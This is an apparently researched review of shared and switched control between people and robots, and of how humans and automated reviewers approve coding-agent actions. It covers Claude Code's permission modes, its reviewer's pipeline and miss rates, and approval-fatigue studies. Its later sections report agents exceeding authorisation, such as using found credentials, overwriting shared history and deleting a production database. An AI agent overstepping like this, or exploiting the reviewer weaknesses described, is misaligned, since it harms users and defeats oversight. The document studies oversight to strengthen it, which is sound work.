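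Mixed-initiative control can switch between the person and the robot instead of blending their commands. Only one of them drives at a time, and either may change who does. Cubuktepe, Topcu and colleagues (2019) note that switching may make people less satisfied, because they usually prefer to keep as much control as possible. Yet full manual control is hard work in the places where such robots are most useful. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, power plant workers with little training drove robots by hand for hours in protective suits. The robots had some autonomous abilities, but the people responsible did not trust these abilities enough to use them.

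Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a controller that decides when such a robot should change modes. A planning program calculates how fast the robot would move towards its target if the map were complete and the sensors perfect. The controller compares this ideal speed with the actual speed and smooths the difference:

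running error = 0.06 × (ideal speed − actual speed) + 0.94 × previous running error

The smoothing keeps a brief pause from triggering a switch. If the robot stands still, the speed difference is at its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, and the running error takes 20 readings to rise from zero to 0.07.

The first version of the controller changed modes whenever the running error passed 0.07. The researchers had chosen this threshold and the smoothing to match when operators switched modes in an earlier experiment, but the controller switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version uses fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly medium and partly large. It never switches while the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving is probably trying to free the robot. The controller can take control from the operator or give it back, and the operator can reverse either change with a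 button. An alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen note announce each switch the controller makes.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze. In one area, artificial noise disturbed the robot's sensors. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same three-dimensional object. In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search a university building for victims. A toy meerkat stood for a living person and a teddy bear for a dead one. A box that was not on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office. After each room, the operator had to sketch on a floor plan what the robot had found.

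| Who could change modes | Time to finish | Perceived workload (higher is worse) | Changes of mode per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: operator only | 419 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation: controller only | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation: either | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by the controller |
| Real robot: nobody, operator always drives | 366 s | 38.9 | 0 |
| Real robot: operator only | 328 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
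| Real robot: either | 350 s | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by the controller |

In the simulation, runs were 11% faster with mixed initiative than when only the operator could switch. But the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain much of the gain. The controller never switched for 4 of the 16 operators. Knowing that it would step in may still have helped, because operators told the researchers they trusted it to keep the robot moving while they worked on the drawings. They also found the runs easiest when only the controller could switch, so not everyone wants to keep control in every task.

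The second experiment was a fairer test because each person tried all three arrangements in a varied order. Operators finished 38 seconds sooner when they could change modes themselves than when they drove throughout. Mixed initiative had an advantage in the simulation, but here its time fell between the other two and did not differ reliably from either.

### When both sides override each other

Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict for control between the operator and the controller. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, though their stated target was the centre of the room. The controller detected that the robot was not progressing towards the target and switched to autonomous driving. The operator, who had not finished, switched back, and the controller could then switch to autonomous driving again. Operators made about 11.7 switches per run with mixed initiative, compared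 with 9.1 when only they could switch. Runs in which the controller switched more often also took longer, though it may have switched more because those operators were already struggling.

The controller already had to wait a couple of seconds between changes, but this didn't prevent the conflict, which outlasted the pause. A longer pause would reduce the switching back and forth but would also delay help to an operator who really was busy. The underlying fault was that the controller measured progress towards a goal the operator had dropped.

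Chiou and colleagues therefore suggest that the controller predict the operator's current goal and consider whether the operator is tired or busy. They also propose negotiated transfers instead of letting each side override the other. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to give up control, while the controller could insist on a transfer in a critical situation. The controller would also explain its reason for proposing a transfer. They did not build or test this.

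A negotiation needs rules for what happens when the operator doesn't answer and when the two sides deadlock. An operator who is busy sketching a floor plan may not answer, and this is when the controller's initiative is most useful. The controller could reasonably take silence as consent if the robot is idle, but if the robot is moving under the operator's command, silence more likely means that the operator is concentrating. For deadlocks, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* has a rule that control returns to the robot only when both agree. This rule would have ended most of the conflicts in the search experiment, but it would have left the robot idle whenever the operator forgot about it.

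Negotiation also takes time, so the request has to come early. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a car that predicts situations it cannot handle. A planning program simulates where the car's present decisions will lead, and a second program checks the predicted states against descriptions of dangerous situations. If the planner finds a safer alternative, the car can take it without a handover. Otherwise the car requests a handover early and explains why in a short sentence. It may also take over if the driver does not respond.

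Chiou and colleagues' controller, by contrast, reacts only after performance has dropped. A controller that looks ahead gives a slow overseer more time, but only for dangers that the model contains. Wiehr and colleagues planned to compare four kinds of request in a driving simulator: a beep alone, a beep after an early request, a beep followed by an explanation, and all three together. Their paper describes the design but reports no results, so it doesn't show whether the explanations help.

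### What each design demands of the overseer

Blending is the form of control least suited to a slow overseer because it uses the person's command at every moment. Researchers encountered this problem early with robots in space. Hagenow and colleagues write that supervisory control, in which the person sets goals and the machine works out the movements, was a response to settings where direct control was impractical, such as those with long delays. In Trautman's example, an operator sees a gap between obstacles starting to close and steers right, but the command arrives a second late. The blending rule gives the command little weight because it is old, so the robot heads for the gap. If the rule gave old commands full weight, the robot would have the same trouble with delay as a remotely driven car.

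Switching modes requires a fast link only while the person is driving. If the connection fails, a robot that can switch modes on its own can start driving autonomously, which Chiou and colleagues consider one of the main reasons for mixed initiative. They did not test a complete loss of contact. Haptic control of a car doesn't need a network because the driver sits at the wheel, but the collisions in van Dintel's study show that it can't compensate for a driver who reacts too late.

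When an overseer's time is valuable, how much the system helps matters less than how much of the time the person must attend. Blending can make each movement easier without freeing the operator for other work. In Chiou and colleagues' simulation, the robot drove itself for 53% of the time under mixed initiative, which gave the operator long stretches for the second task. Haptic guidance after a takeover also demands little of the driver's time if it is needed only for the few seconds before driving becomes steady. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* describes a system that uses shared steering in this limited way, with gradual transitions when the automation switches off for an overtaking manoeuvre and when it comes back on.

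An overseer who lacks information can do harm in any of these designs, but more in some than in others. A driver who feels the wheel pull to the left learns which way the automation is steering, but not whether it is reacting to a hidden car or a faulty sensor. An operator who takes over a robot completely can at least look around before moving it, whereas under blending a mistaken command affects the movement immediately.

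Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, measured how much an adviser's knowledge can affect a learning controller's performance. The controller had to coordinate with a partner whose inner state it could not see, and it could ask an adviser what to do. The "teacher" adviser knew the whole system, while the "expert" knew only the partner's side and recommended whatever was best for the partner's next step. In one task, the controller had to accept an early failure to succeed later. It failed 1% of the time when it always asked the teacher, 99% when it always asked the expert, and a little under half the time without advice.

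Avraham and Mirsky designed that task to be difficult, so the 99% is not a forecast for real robots. They also tested a simulated moon landing in which both advisers had the same information. The controller failed 34% of the time without advice and never failed when it asked for advice at each of the 200 steps. When it followed a rule to ask only when unsure, it asked about 20 questions and failed 24% of the time. The rule cut the number of questions by about 90% but lost about 70% of the reduction in failures.

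## Two-way takeover and one person supervising many robots

The search robot's operators rescued it many times, but it learned nothing from their help. In interactive imitation learning, each rescue also becomes training data. *RoboCopilot* (2025) describes the basic loop. The robot trains to copy human demonstrations of a task, then tries the task while a person watches. When it starts to fail, the person takes over, corrects the problem and gives control back. The robot trains on the correction and tries again. In the *EXPO-FT* (2026) experiments, people stepped in often at first and not at all by the end.

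Corrections start from the positions that a clumsy robot gets into. More demonstrations would not replace corrections, because skilled people seldom get into those positions and so seldom show how to recover from them. If the gripper drifts slightly off an object, the robot may face a situation that no demonstration covers, and its next movement can make things worse.

In RoboCopilot, the person decides when to take over and when to give back control. This requires constant watching, so one person can't supervise many robots this way. The robot can instead ask the person to take over, and it then needs one rule for when to ask and another for when control returns to it.

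### Why asking and handing back need different thresholds

Suppose a robot calls for help when its risk score is above 0.50 and takes control back when the score is below 0.50. If the score goes from 0.49 to 0.51, 0.48 and then 0.52, control switches at every step. If the robot takes control back only below 0.30, the same scores cause a single transfer. Using separate thresholds like this is called hysteresis, and thermostats do it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. The ideal switching rule described earlier has a similar gap between thresholds whenever a change of control carries a penalty.

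*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier robot-learning method, SafeDAgger, which predicts whether the robot's next action would differ too much from the supervisor's. SafeDAgger gives the supervisor control when it predicts too large a difference and returns control as soon as it no longer does. LazyDAgger uses the same test to give the supervisor control but a stricter one to return it. While the supervisor acts, the program can compare the robot's proposed action directly with the supervisor's, so it needs no prediction. It returns control only when the difference falls below a limit that is lower than the one used for giving the supervisor control.

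They measured the supervisor's burden much as the earlier cost model does. Each of the supervisor's actions counts as 1, and each change of control counts as L, the time it takes, measured in actions. Every intervention involves two changes of control, so ten interventions of two actions each add up to a burden of 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each add up to 4L + 20. L may be large if the supervisor has to walk over to the robot.

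On three simulated walking and running robots, with a trained program as supervisor, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer changes of control than SafeDAgger, but its interventions lasted longer. For the robot with the smallest reduction, LazyDAgger lowered the total burden only if a change of control took longer than 7.6 actions.

A real robot arm then had to smooth, align and fold a cloth with a person's help, ten times with each method. With LazyDAgger it succeeded 8 times, with 21 changes of control and 43 actions by the person. With SafeDAgger it succeeded twice, with 53 changes and 34 actions. SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot before the difficult part was over, and the robot ran out of permitted actions. Both LazyDAgger failures happened because the robot did not ask for help when it needed it, which a stricter rule for returning control cannot fix.

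### Novelty, risk and a budget for interruptions

A difference between the robot's action and the person's is a poor measure of danger. A large difference hardly matters while the gripper moves through empty air, and a small one can ruin a grasp. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces it with two other reasons to ask:

- Novelty. The program trains several versions of the robot's controller on different samples of the data and measures how much their proposed actions disagree. They tend to disagree where they have seen few examples.
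- Risk. A separate model estimates the robot's chance of completing the task, and the risk is 1 minus this estimate. It can detect places that are familiar but easy to get wrong, such as the moment when a ring must go over a peg.

The supervisor sets a budget for the robot's requests for help, such as 1% of steps. The program then sets separate thresholds for novelty and risk, each at a value that only 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded. Because either one can trigger a request, the total can be nearly twice the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. To get control back, the robot must propose nearly the same action as the person, and its risk must be below the median of its earlier states.

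After training with ThriftyDAgger on that task in simulation, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 when a person had decided when to step in during training, 48 with LazyDAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger. Removing either novelty or risk from ThriftyDAgger lowered its score to 49. Some of ThriftyDAgger's lead may come from having more human data, since people contributed about 44 actions per successful training attempt, compared with 20 when they decided when to step in.

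The same paper also tested ten people who each supervised three simulated robots. Between requests, they played a card memory game as a stand-in for other work. When they had to decide for themselves when to step in, they watched the robots throughout and did not play the game.

| Who decides when the person takes over | Interventions | Person's actions | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
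|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The comparison between SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger shows the effect of a stricter handback most clearly. With LazyDAgger, people did almost as much work on the robots but were interrupted half as often, and the robots completed more tasks. ThriftyDAgger improved on this by choosing better moments to interrupt people. Ten people in short simulated sessions are enough to show a difference this large, but not how the methods compare over a working day.

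### AutoIntervene's two tests

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, August 2026) uses different comparisons, as well as different thresholds, for each direction of handoff. The system stores successful runs of a task. Several times a second, it checks whether the current scene looks like a stored one and whether the robot's planned movements resemble those that followed in the stored run.

While the robot is in control, the system searches only the stored moments around the current stage of the task, because an earlier stage may look similar but require a different movement. While the person is in control, it searches every stage, since the person may have completed part of the task. The thresholds are based on expert runs that the robot did not train on. Each threshold for asking for help is set so that 5% of the moments in these runs would fail it, and each threshold for handing control back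 to the robot is set so that 30% would fail it. Control changes only after two results in a row agree.

To test the transfers, Tang and Zhi had a two-armed robot open the lid of a box. For each method, they moved the box by 5 cm in ten runs, so that the robot missed its grasp, and changed nothing in ten others. They compared AutoIntervene with LazyDAgger and with RND-DAgger, which uses a single novelty threshold for both directions and waits for several low scores before it hands back control.

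| Method | Called the person in time, of 10 disturbed runs | Then handed back correctly | Normal runs with a needless takeover, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| LazyDAgger | 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 |
| RND-DAgger, 5 low scores | 8 | 0 of 8 | 9 |
| RND-DAgger, 30 low scores | 8 | 6 of 8 | 9 |

RND-DAgger repeatedly switched control back and forth between the robot and the person. Only 8 of its takeovers in the ten disturbed runs were valid. That was 16% of the total, which implies about 50 takeovers, the most allowed by the limit of five per run. A longer wait before handback delayed the next switch but didn't prevent it. LazyDAgger never gave control back to the robot, because the robot's proposed actions kept differing from the person's corrective actions. Separate thresholds for takeover and handback are therefore not enough if the quantity they apply to stays high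 during a recovery.

Ten perfect runs establish little about how reliable AutoIntervene is. A system that interrupted one normal run in five would still complete ten without interruption about 11% of the time. With no false alarms or missed failures in ten runs each, the true rate of either could be as high as 26%. AutoIntervene detected the failure 10 times and RND-DAgger 8 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in needless takeovers, 0 against 8 or 9, is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one task, one disturbance and one set of settings for each method. Tang and Zhi also did not test AutoIntervene with a single shared threshold, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of having two.

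The training results draw on more data, with 25 attempts at each of seven tasks. With the automatic version, the robot's average success rate rose from 31% to 80% after two rounds of corrections, using 123 seconds of a person's control per task. When the person chose when to make both transfers, it rose to 69%, using 180 seconds. The automatic version did better on five of the seven tasks. However, each round used corrections from only five successful runs per task, and a different five might have produced a better or worse robot.

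### Rescues that come too late

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a late takeover may rescue the object without preventing a dangerous contact. For example, a person might take over in time to catch a slipping glass, but after the gripper has struck someone's hand. This is an observation from a review, not an experimental result, but data on when people step in support it.

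*Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions and found that the robot's current action looked about equally good whether or not the person then took over. People took over after a stretch in which progress had stalled or reversed. They apparently react to a trend, which they can see only after several steps have gone badly. The AutoIntervene test allowed for this delay by counting a takeover as valid up to three seconds after the failed grasp, which is soon enough when the object is a box lid.

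ThriftyDAgger's risk score does not solve this problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the score estimates whether the task will fail, not whether anyone will get hurt. A robot may be very likely to deliver a cup but also likely to hit someone's elbow on the way. The survey concludes that human takeover should complement physical safety mechanisms, not replace them.

*CarryOn* (2026) uses a shield to check each planned movement for dangerous contact before the robot makes it, and a separate recovery program that intervenes after part of a task has failed. Training on safe demonstrations alone did not make the robot controller safe. After training on 19,664 of them, it still broke safety constraints in 52.6% of 900 test runs, compared with 71.1% before.

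### Who gets credit after a rescue

A robot that learns from rewards can also learn the wrong lesson from a rescue. Suppose the robot grips an egg too hard, and a person takes over and places it safely in its holder. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a success to the actions that came before it, so the robot learns that its grip was good.

*TORL-VLA* (2026) stops the credit at the takeover. The usual estimate of an action's value is

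value = immediate reward + discounted value of what follows

A second estimate uses the same formula until a person takes over. For the robot's last stretch of movement before the takeover, this estimate leaves out the value of what follows and subtracts a penalty of 1, so the bad grip scores about −1 instead of nearly +1. Training uses both estimates, and the robot still learns to imitate the person's correction.

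With the full method, a robot arm completed a sequence of cup, latch and egg tasks in 28 of 30 attempts. Without the second estimate, it had two or three fewer successes out of 30 on each separate task. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, though all three were in the same direction.

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides each run by who was in control. If the robot acts for 20 seconds, a person for 5 and the robot for another 15, only the final 15 seconds are labelled "success" or "failure". The person's 5 seconds serve as a demonstration. This also avoids blaming a good correction for a later failure. Success rates on three two-handed tasks rose from 36% to 92%, from 44% to 88% and from 12% to 38%. The method changed several things at once, so these figures don't show how much the labelling contributed.

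If a takeover was unnecessary, TORL-VLA's penalty would teach the robot to avoid a sound action, while Fang and colleagues' rule would only leave some data unlabelled. The corrections may also be poor. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, assumes that their quality varies because humanoids are hard to control remotely.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. The number of robots one person can run is the fan-out:

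fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With 60 seconds of neglect time and 15 of interaction time, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While one robot works alone for a minute, the operator can help four others for 15 seconds each.

This result holds only if the robots request help one at a time, each just as the operator finishes with the last. If all five ask at once, the last one waits a minute. If requests instead come at random and the help varies randomly in length, with the same averages as before, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 19 seconds, which is longer than the help itself takes on average. With three robots the wait falls to about 7 seconds, but the operator has nothing to do 45% of the time. Waits grow much longer when a single event causes many robots to request help at once, as the San Francisco blackout did with robotaxis.

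The formula also assumes that the operator notices and understands each request at once. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list three reasons a vehicle may have to wait: the operator is working out and applying a solution, other vehicles are ahead of it in the queue, or the operator has not yet responded to a new situation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that the third kind of waiting reduced an operator's capacity by 36%, even in a highly automated system where the operator handled only exceptions. A similar reduction would bring the five robots down to about three.

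A one-way takeover is especially wasteful in a fleet. Suppose the operator takes over one robot for good with ten minutes left in its task. The other four robots need help after about a minute and then stand still for nine, so the fleet loses about 36 robot-minutes to finish one task. In the earlier cost model, each overseer step had a fixed cost c. Here c includes the work that the waiting robots don't do, which favours short interventions. But if interventions are too short, the operator spends most of their time working out what each robot was doing.

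### Ranking the requests

When several robots need help, somebody has to decide who goes first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, give each robot a priority score at every step and assign people as follows:

1. A person who has just started helping a robot stays for a minimum time, which limits flicker.
2. After that, the person stays for as long as the robot remains a high priority.
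3. A free person goes to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

Their preferred ranking puts stuck robots first, since these do nothing until a person resets them. Next come robots that are unsure what to do, and then those at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, however, stuck robots wait while people give demonstrations, because a poorly trained robot would soon get stuck again.

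They judged each ranking by its return on human effort, which is roughly the number of tasks the fleet completes per unit of human time. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, their ranking scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. Its advantage was smaller when robot hands had to turn a cube, because the task was so hard that the hands usually dropped the cube again after a reset.

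The supervisors in those simulations were programs. In a test with four real robot arms and two people working over the internet, the ranking still did best, but only by a small margin. One reason, Hoque and colleagues suggest, is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a robot that copies them appears uncertain even when any of its options would work. Ranking by uncertainty also leaves out the intervention advantage.

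The method assumes that supervisors can move between robots instantly and understand each situation perfectly as soon as they arrive, so it probably overstates how often they should move. *IIFL* (2023) relaxes a different assumption, that all supervisors act alike.

*Fleet-DAgger* assumes that a waiting robot still needs help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies software agents that can keep looking for an answer after asking a person. If only the person can answer, every answer takes equally long and the agents have no other work, it is best to answer the most important question first. But if an agent will probably settle an important question itself within a minute, it may be better to first answer a less important one that only the person can answer. The paper's method solves the problem exactly for two tasks at a time and uses these solutions to estimate how much the other agents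 lose when one occupies the person.

Planning can also shorten the queue. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) studies delivery robots that need staff to load and unload them. Before sending a robot, the dispatcher simulates the outcome of each choice, because a delivery is of little use if nobody will be free to receive it.

### Letting another program answer first

Some recent systems turn first to another AI model for help and keep a person as backup. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a model that understands images and text can take over a robot from its ordinary controller. In one run, the controller kept fetching a knife instead of a peeler, even after the model reworded the instruction. The model then guided the gripper to the peeler and returned control, and the controller finished the task. Each takeover has a time limit based on how long the skill usually takes, and it ends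 early if there is no progress. After control returns to the controller, the system checks whether it is making progress.

*UniIntervene* (2026) similarly tries automatic recovery first and leaves unresolved cases to people. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned program decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, and a person can still take over for safety.

If a program of this kind settled three out of four requests in the example with five robots, each robot would need a person only every 240 seconds, and the fan-out would rise from 5 to 17. But the remaining requests would be the hardest, and if they took 40 seconds each instead of 15, the fan-out would rise only to 7.

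## Approving the actions of software agents one at a time

Coding agents, too, increasingly send approval requests to another program first. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user for approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default on most of its subscription plans because its data suggested that many users approved prompts without reading them. Much of the evidence on step-by-step approval comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, so even small independent studies matter.

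### What happens to a command

Suppose an agent is fixing a failing test and decides to delete a folder. What happens to the delete command depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What happens to the command | When the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | It waits until the person approves or rejects it | Before every such command |
| Approve a plan | It can run only after the person has approved a plan for the whole task | Before the work starts |
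| Watch and interrupt | It runs at once | While the agent works, by stopping it |
| Take over | The person lets it run or does the next steps by hand | At any step |
| Automated review | A second model lets it run or blocks it | If the agent asks after a block, or after several blocks |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code. Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Another mode allows file edits without asking, and a planning mode lets the agent explore before it changes anything. A mode for unattended scripts refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt. Auto mode uses the automated reviewer. A bypass mode runs nearly everything without asking, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. Users can switch modes during a session and name tools that no mode may approve by itself.

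Other makers offer similar choices. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review setting that passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) used CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights the click or text the agent proposes. The user can let the agent proceed, pause it, or take over the browser and later give control back.

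### How approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts about individual actions. Careful users could also have a high approval rate, since most commands are harmless. If an agent made one bad request in a hundred, a perfect overseer would approve 99%. But users also took steps to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything.

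Surveys that cover several makers' products have had similar results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully may be lower than reported.

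Developers who carefully review the code that agents write don't seem to be much more careful when approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used several agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance. Code review can't replace reviewing actions, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

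Awareness of danger does not seem to make developers more careful either. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action. However, developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

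### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on the same commands.

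People rejected 13.6% of them and the reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People therefore caught only 6 of the reviewer's 116 misses. If every command had needed approval from both a person and the reviewer, the pair would have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than the reviewer alone. People who saw fewer prompts might read each one more closely, but the experiment did not test this.

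Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This fits the idea that approval becomes automatic. But each tester met only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

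The testers also had less to lose than a developer with a live database, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Engineers who work on systems they know would probably catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the reviewer. The published results also omit how many harmless commands each side blocked, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall.

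Anthropic's other comparison uses sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

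### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens to an action:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
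4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If the decision is still to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way round the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running as a script with nobody to ask, it stops.

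The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. But the reviewer may be unable to trace where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

The second look greatly reduces needless blocks but lets through more actions that should be blocked. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full process's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

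In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. According to the same article, typical overeager behaviour includes using a credential that the agent happened to find. The PocketOS agent did this in another company's tool.

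A command's text may also reveal too little about its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where the tool run by the command was harmful in one task and harmless in the other. Automated approvers that read only the text blocked both. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not needless blocks, while checking its observed effects reduced both. A human overseer who sees only the command has the same problem.

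The return to manual approval should be rare in ordinary work. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 actions to accumulate twenty needless blocks. A session that reaches twenty blocks sooner probably contains a real disagreement about what the agent may do. The person who has to judge it may have been away for an hour, and would then have to catch up just when their judgment is most needed. But unlike the testers, they know that something is wrong.

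### Passing doubtful actions to a person

The reviewer could also send every doubtful action straight to the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. One group reviewed every action. For the second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 excessive ones, to the user. The third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

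| Who decides | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model, which refers doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | about 40% | 129 s |

The model picked out every excessive action, but people approved 46% of those it referred to them. Removing the harmless prompts saved time without making people stricter about the rest. Reviewing only 18 actions caused little fatigue, so the benefit might be larger over a working day.

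The advance rules did worst, mainly because people put off deciding. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the other groups, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Approving an excessive action was not always a mistake. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call. Excluding that action, people in the second group still approved 40% of the excessive actions, including permanently deleting an old timesheet 16 times out of 44. As with Anthropic's testers, nothing real was at stake, but the result still suggests that a reviewer that refers actions to people protects less well than its accuracy implies. Claude Code's reviewer blocks the action first, and the agent then usually finds a safer way by itself.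 But as Anthropic notes, the agent may also ask the user for approval after a single block, and the user could then approve an excessive action too.

### Approving the plan instead

Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for individual actions. Anthropic explains that plan approval moves oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, which is where it finds users most want to exercise judgement. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, which the person who set the task is best placed to judge. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet carried any of it out.

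The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed had similar priorities. They had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in over a risky command. A good plan would reveal many problems of the first three kinds before the agent did any work.

But users may reject a plan only because they want a different design, so the 39% does not show that people catch dangerous plans. A plan also can't include commands that the agent chooses later. For example, a plan for the PocketOS agent's repair would probably not have mentioned deleting the database.

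Later checkpoints could fill part of this gap. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmations during a task with a single check at the end, which it describes as the dominant practice. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

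Individual checks can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

### Watching and interrupting

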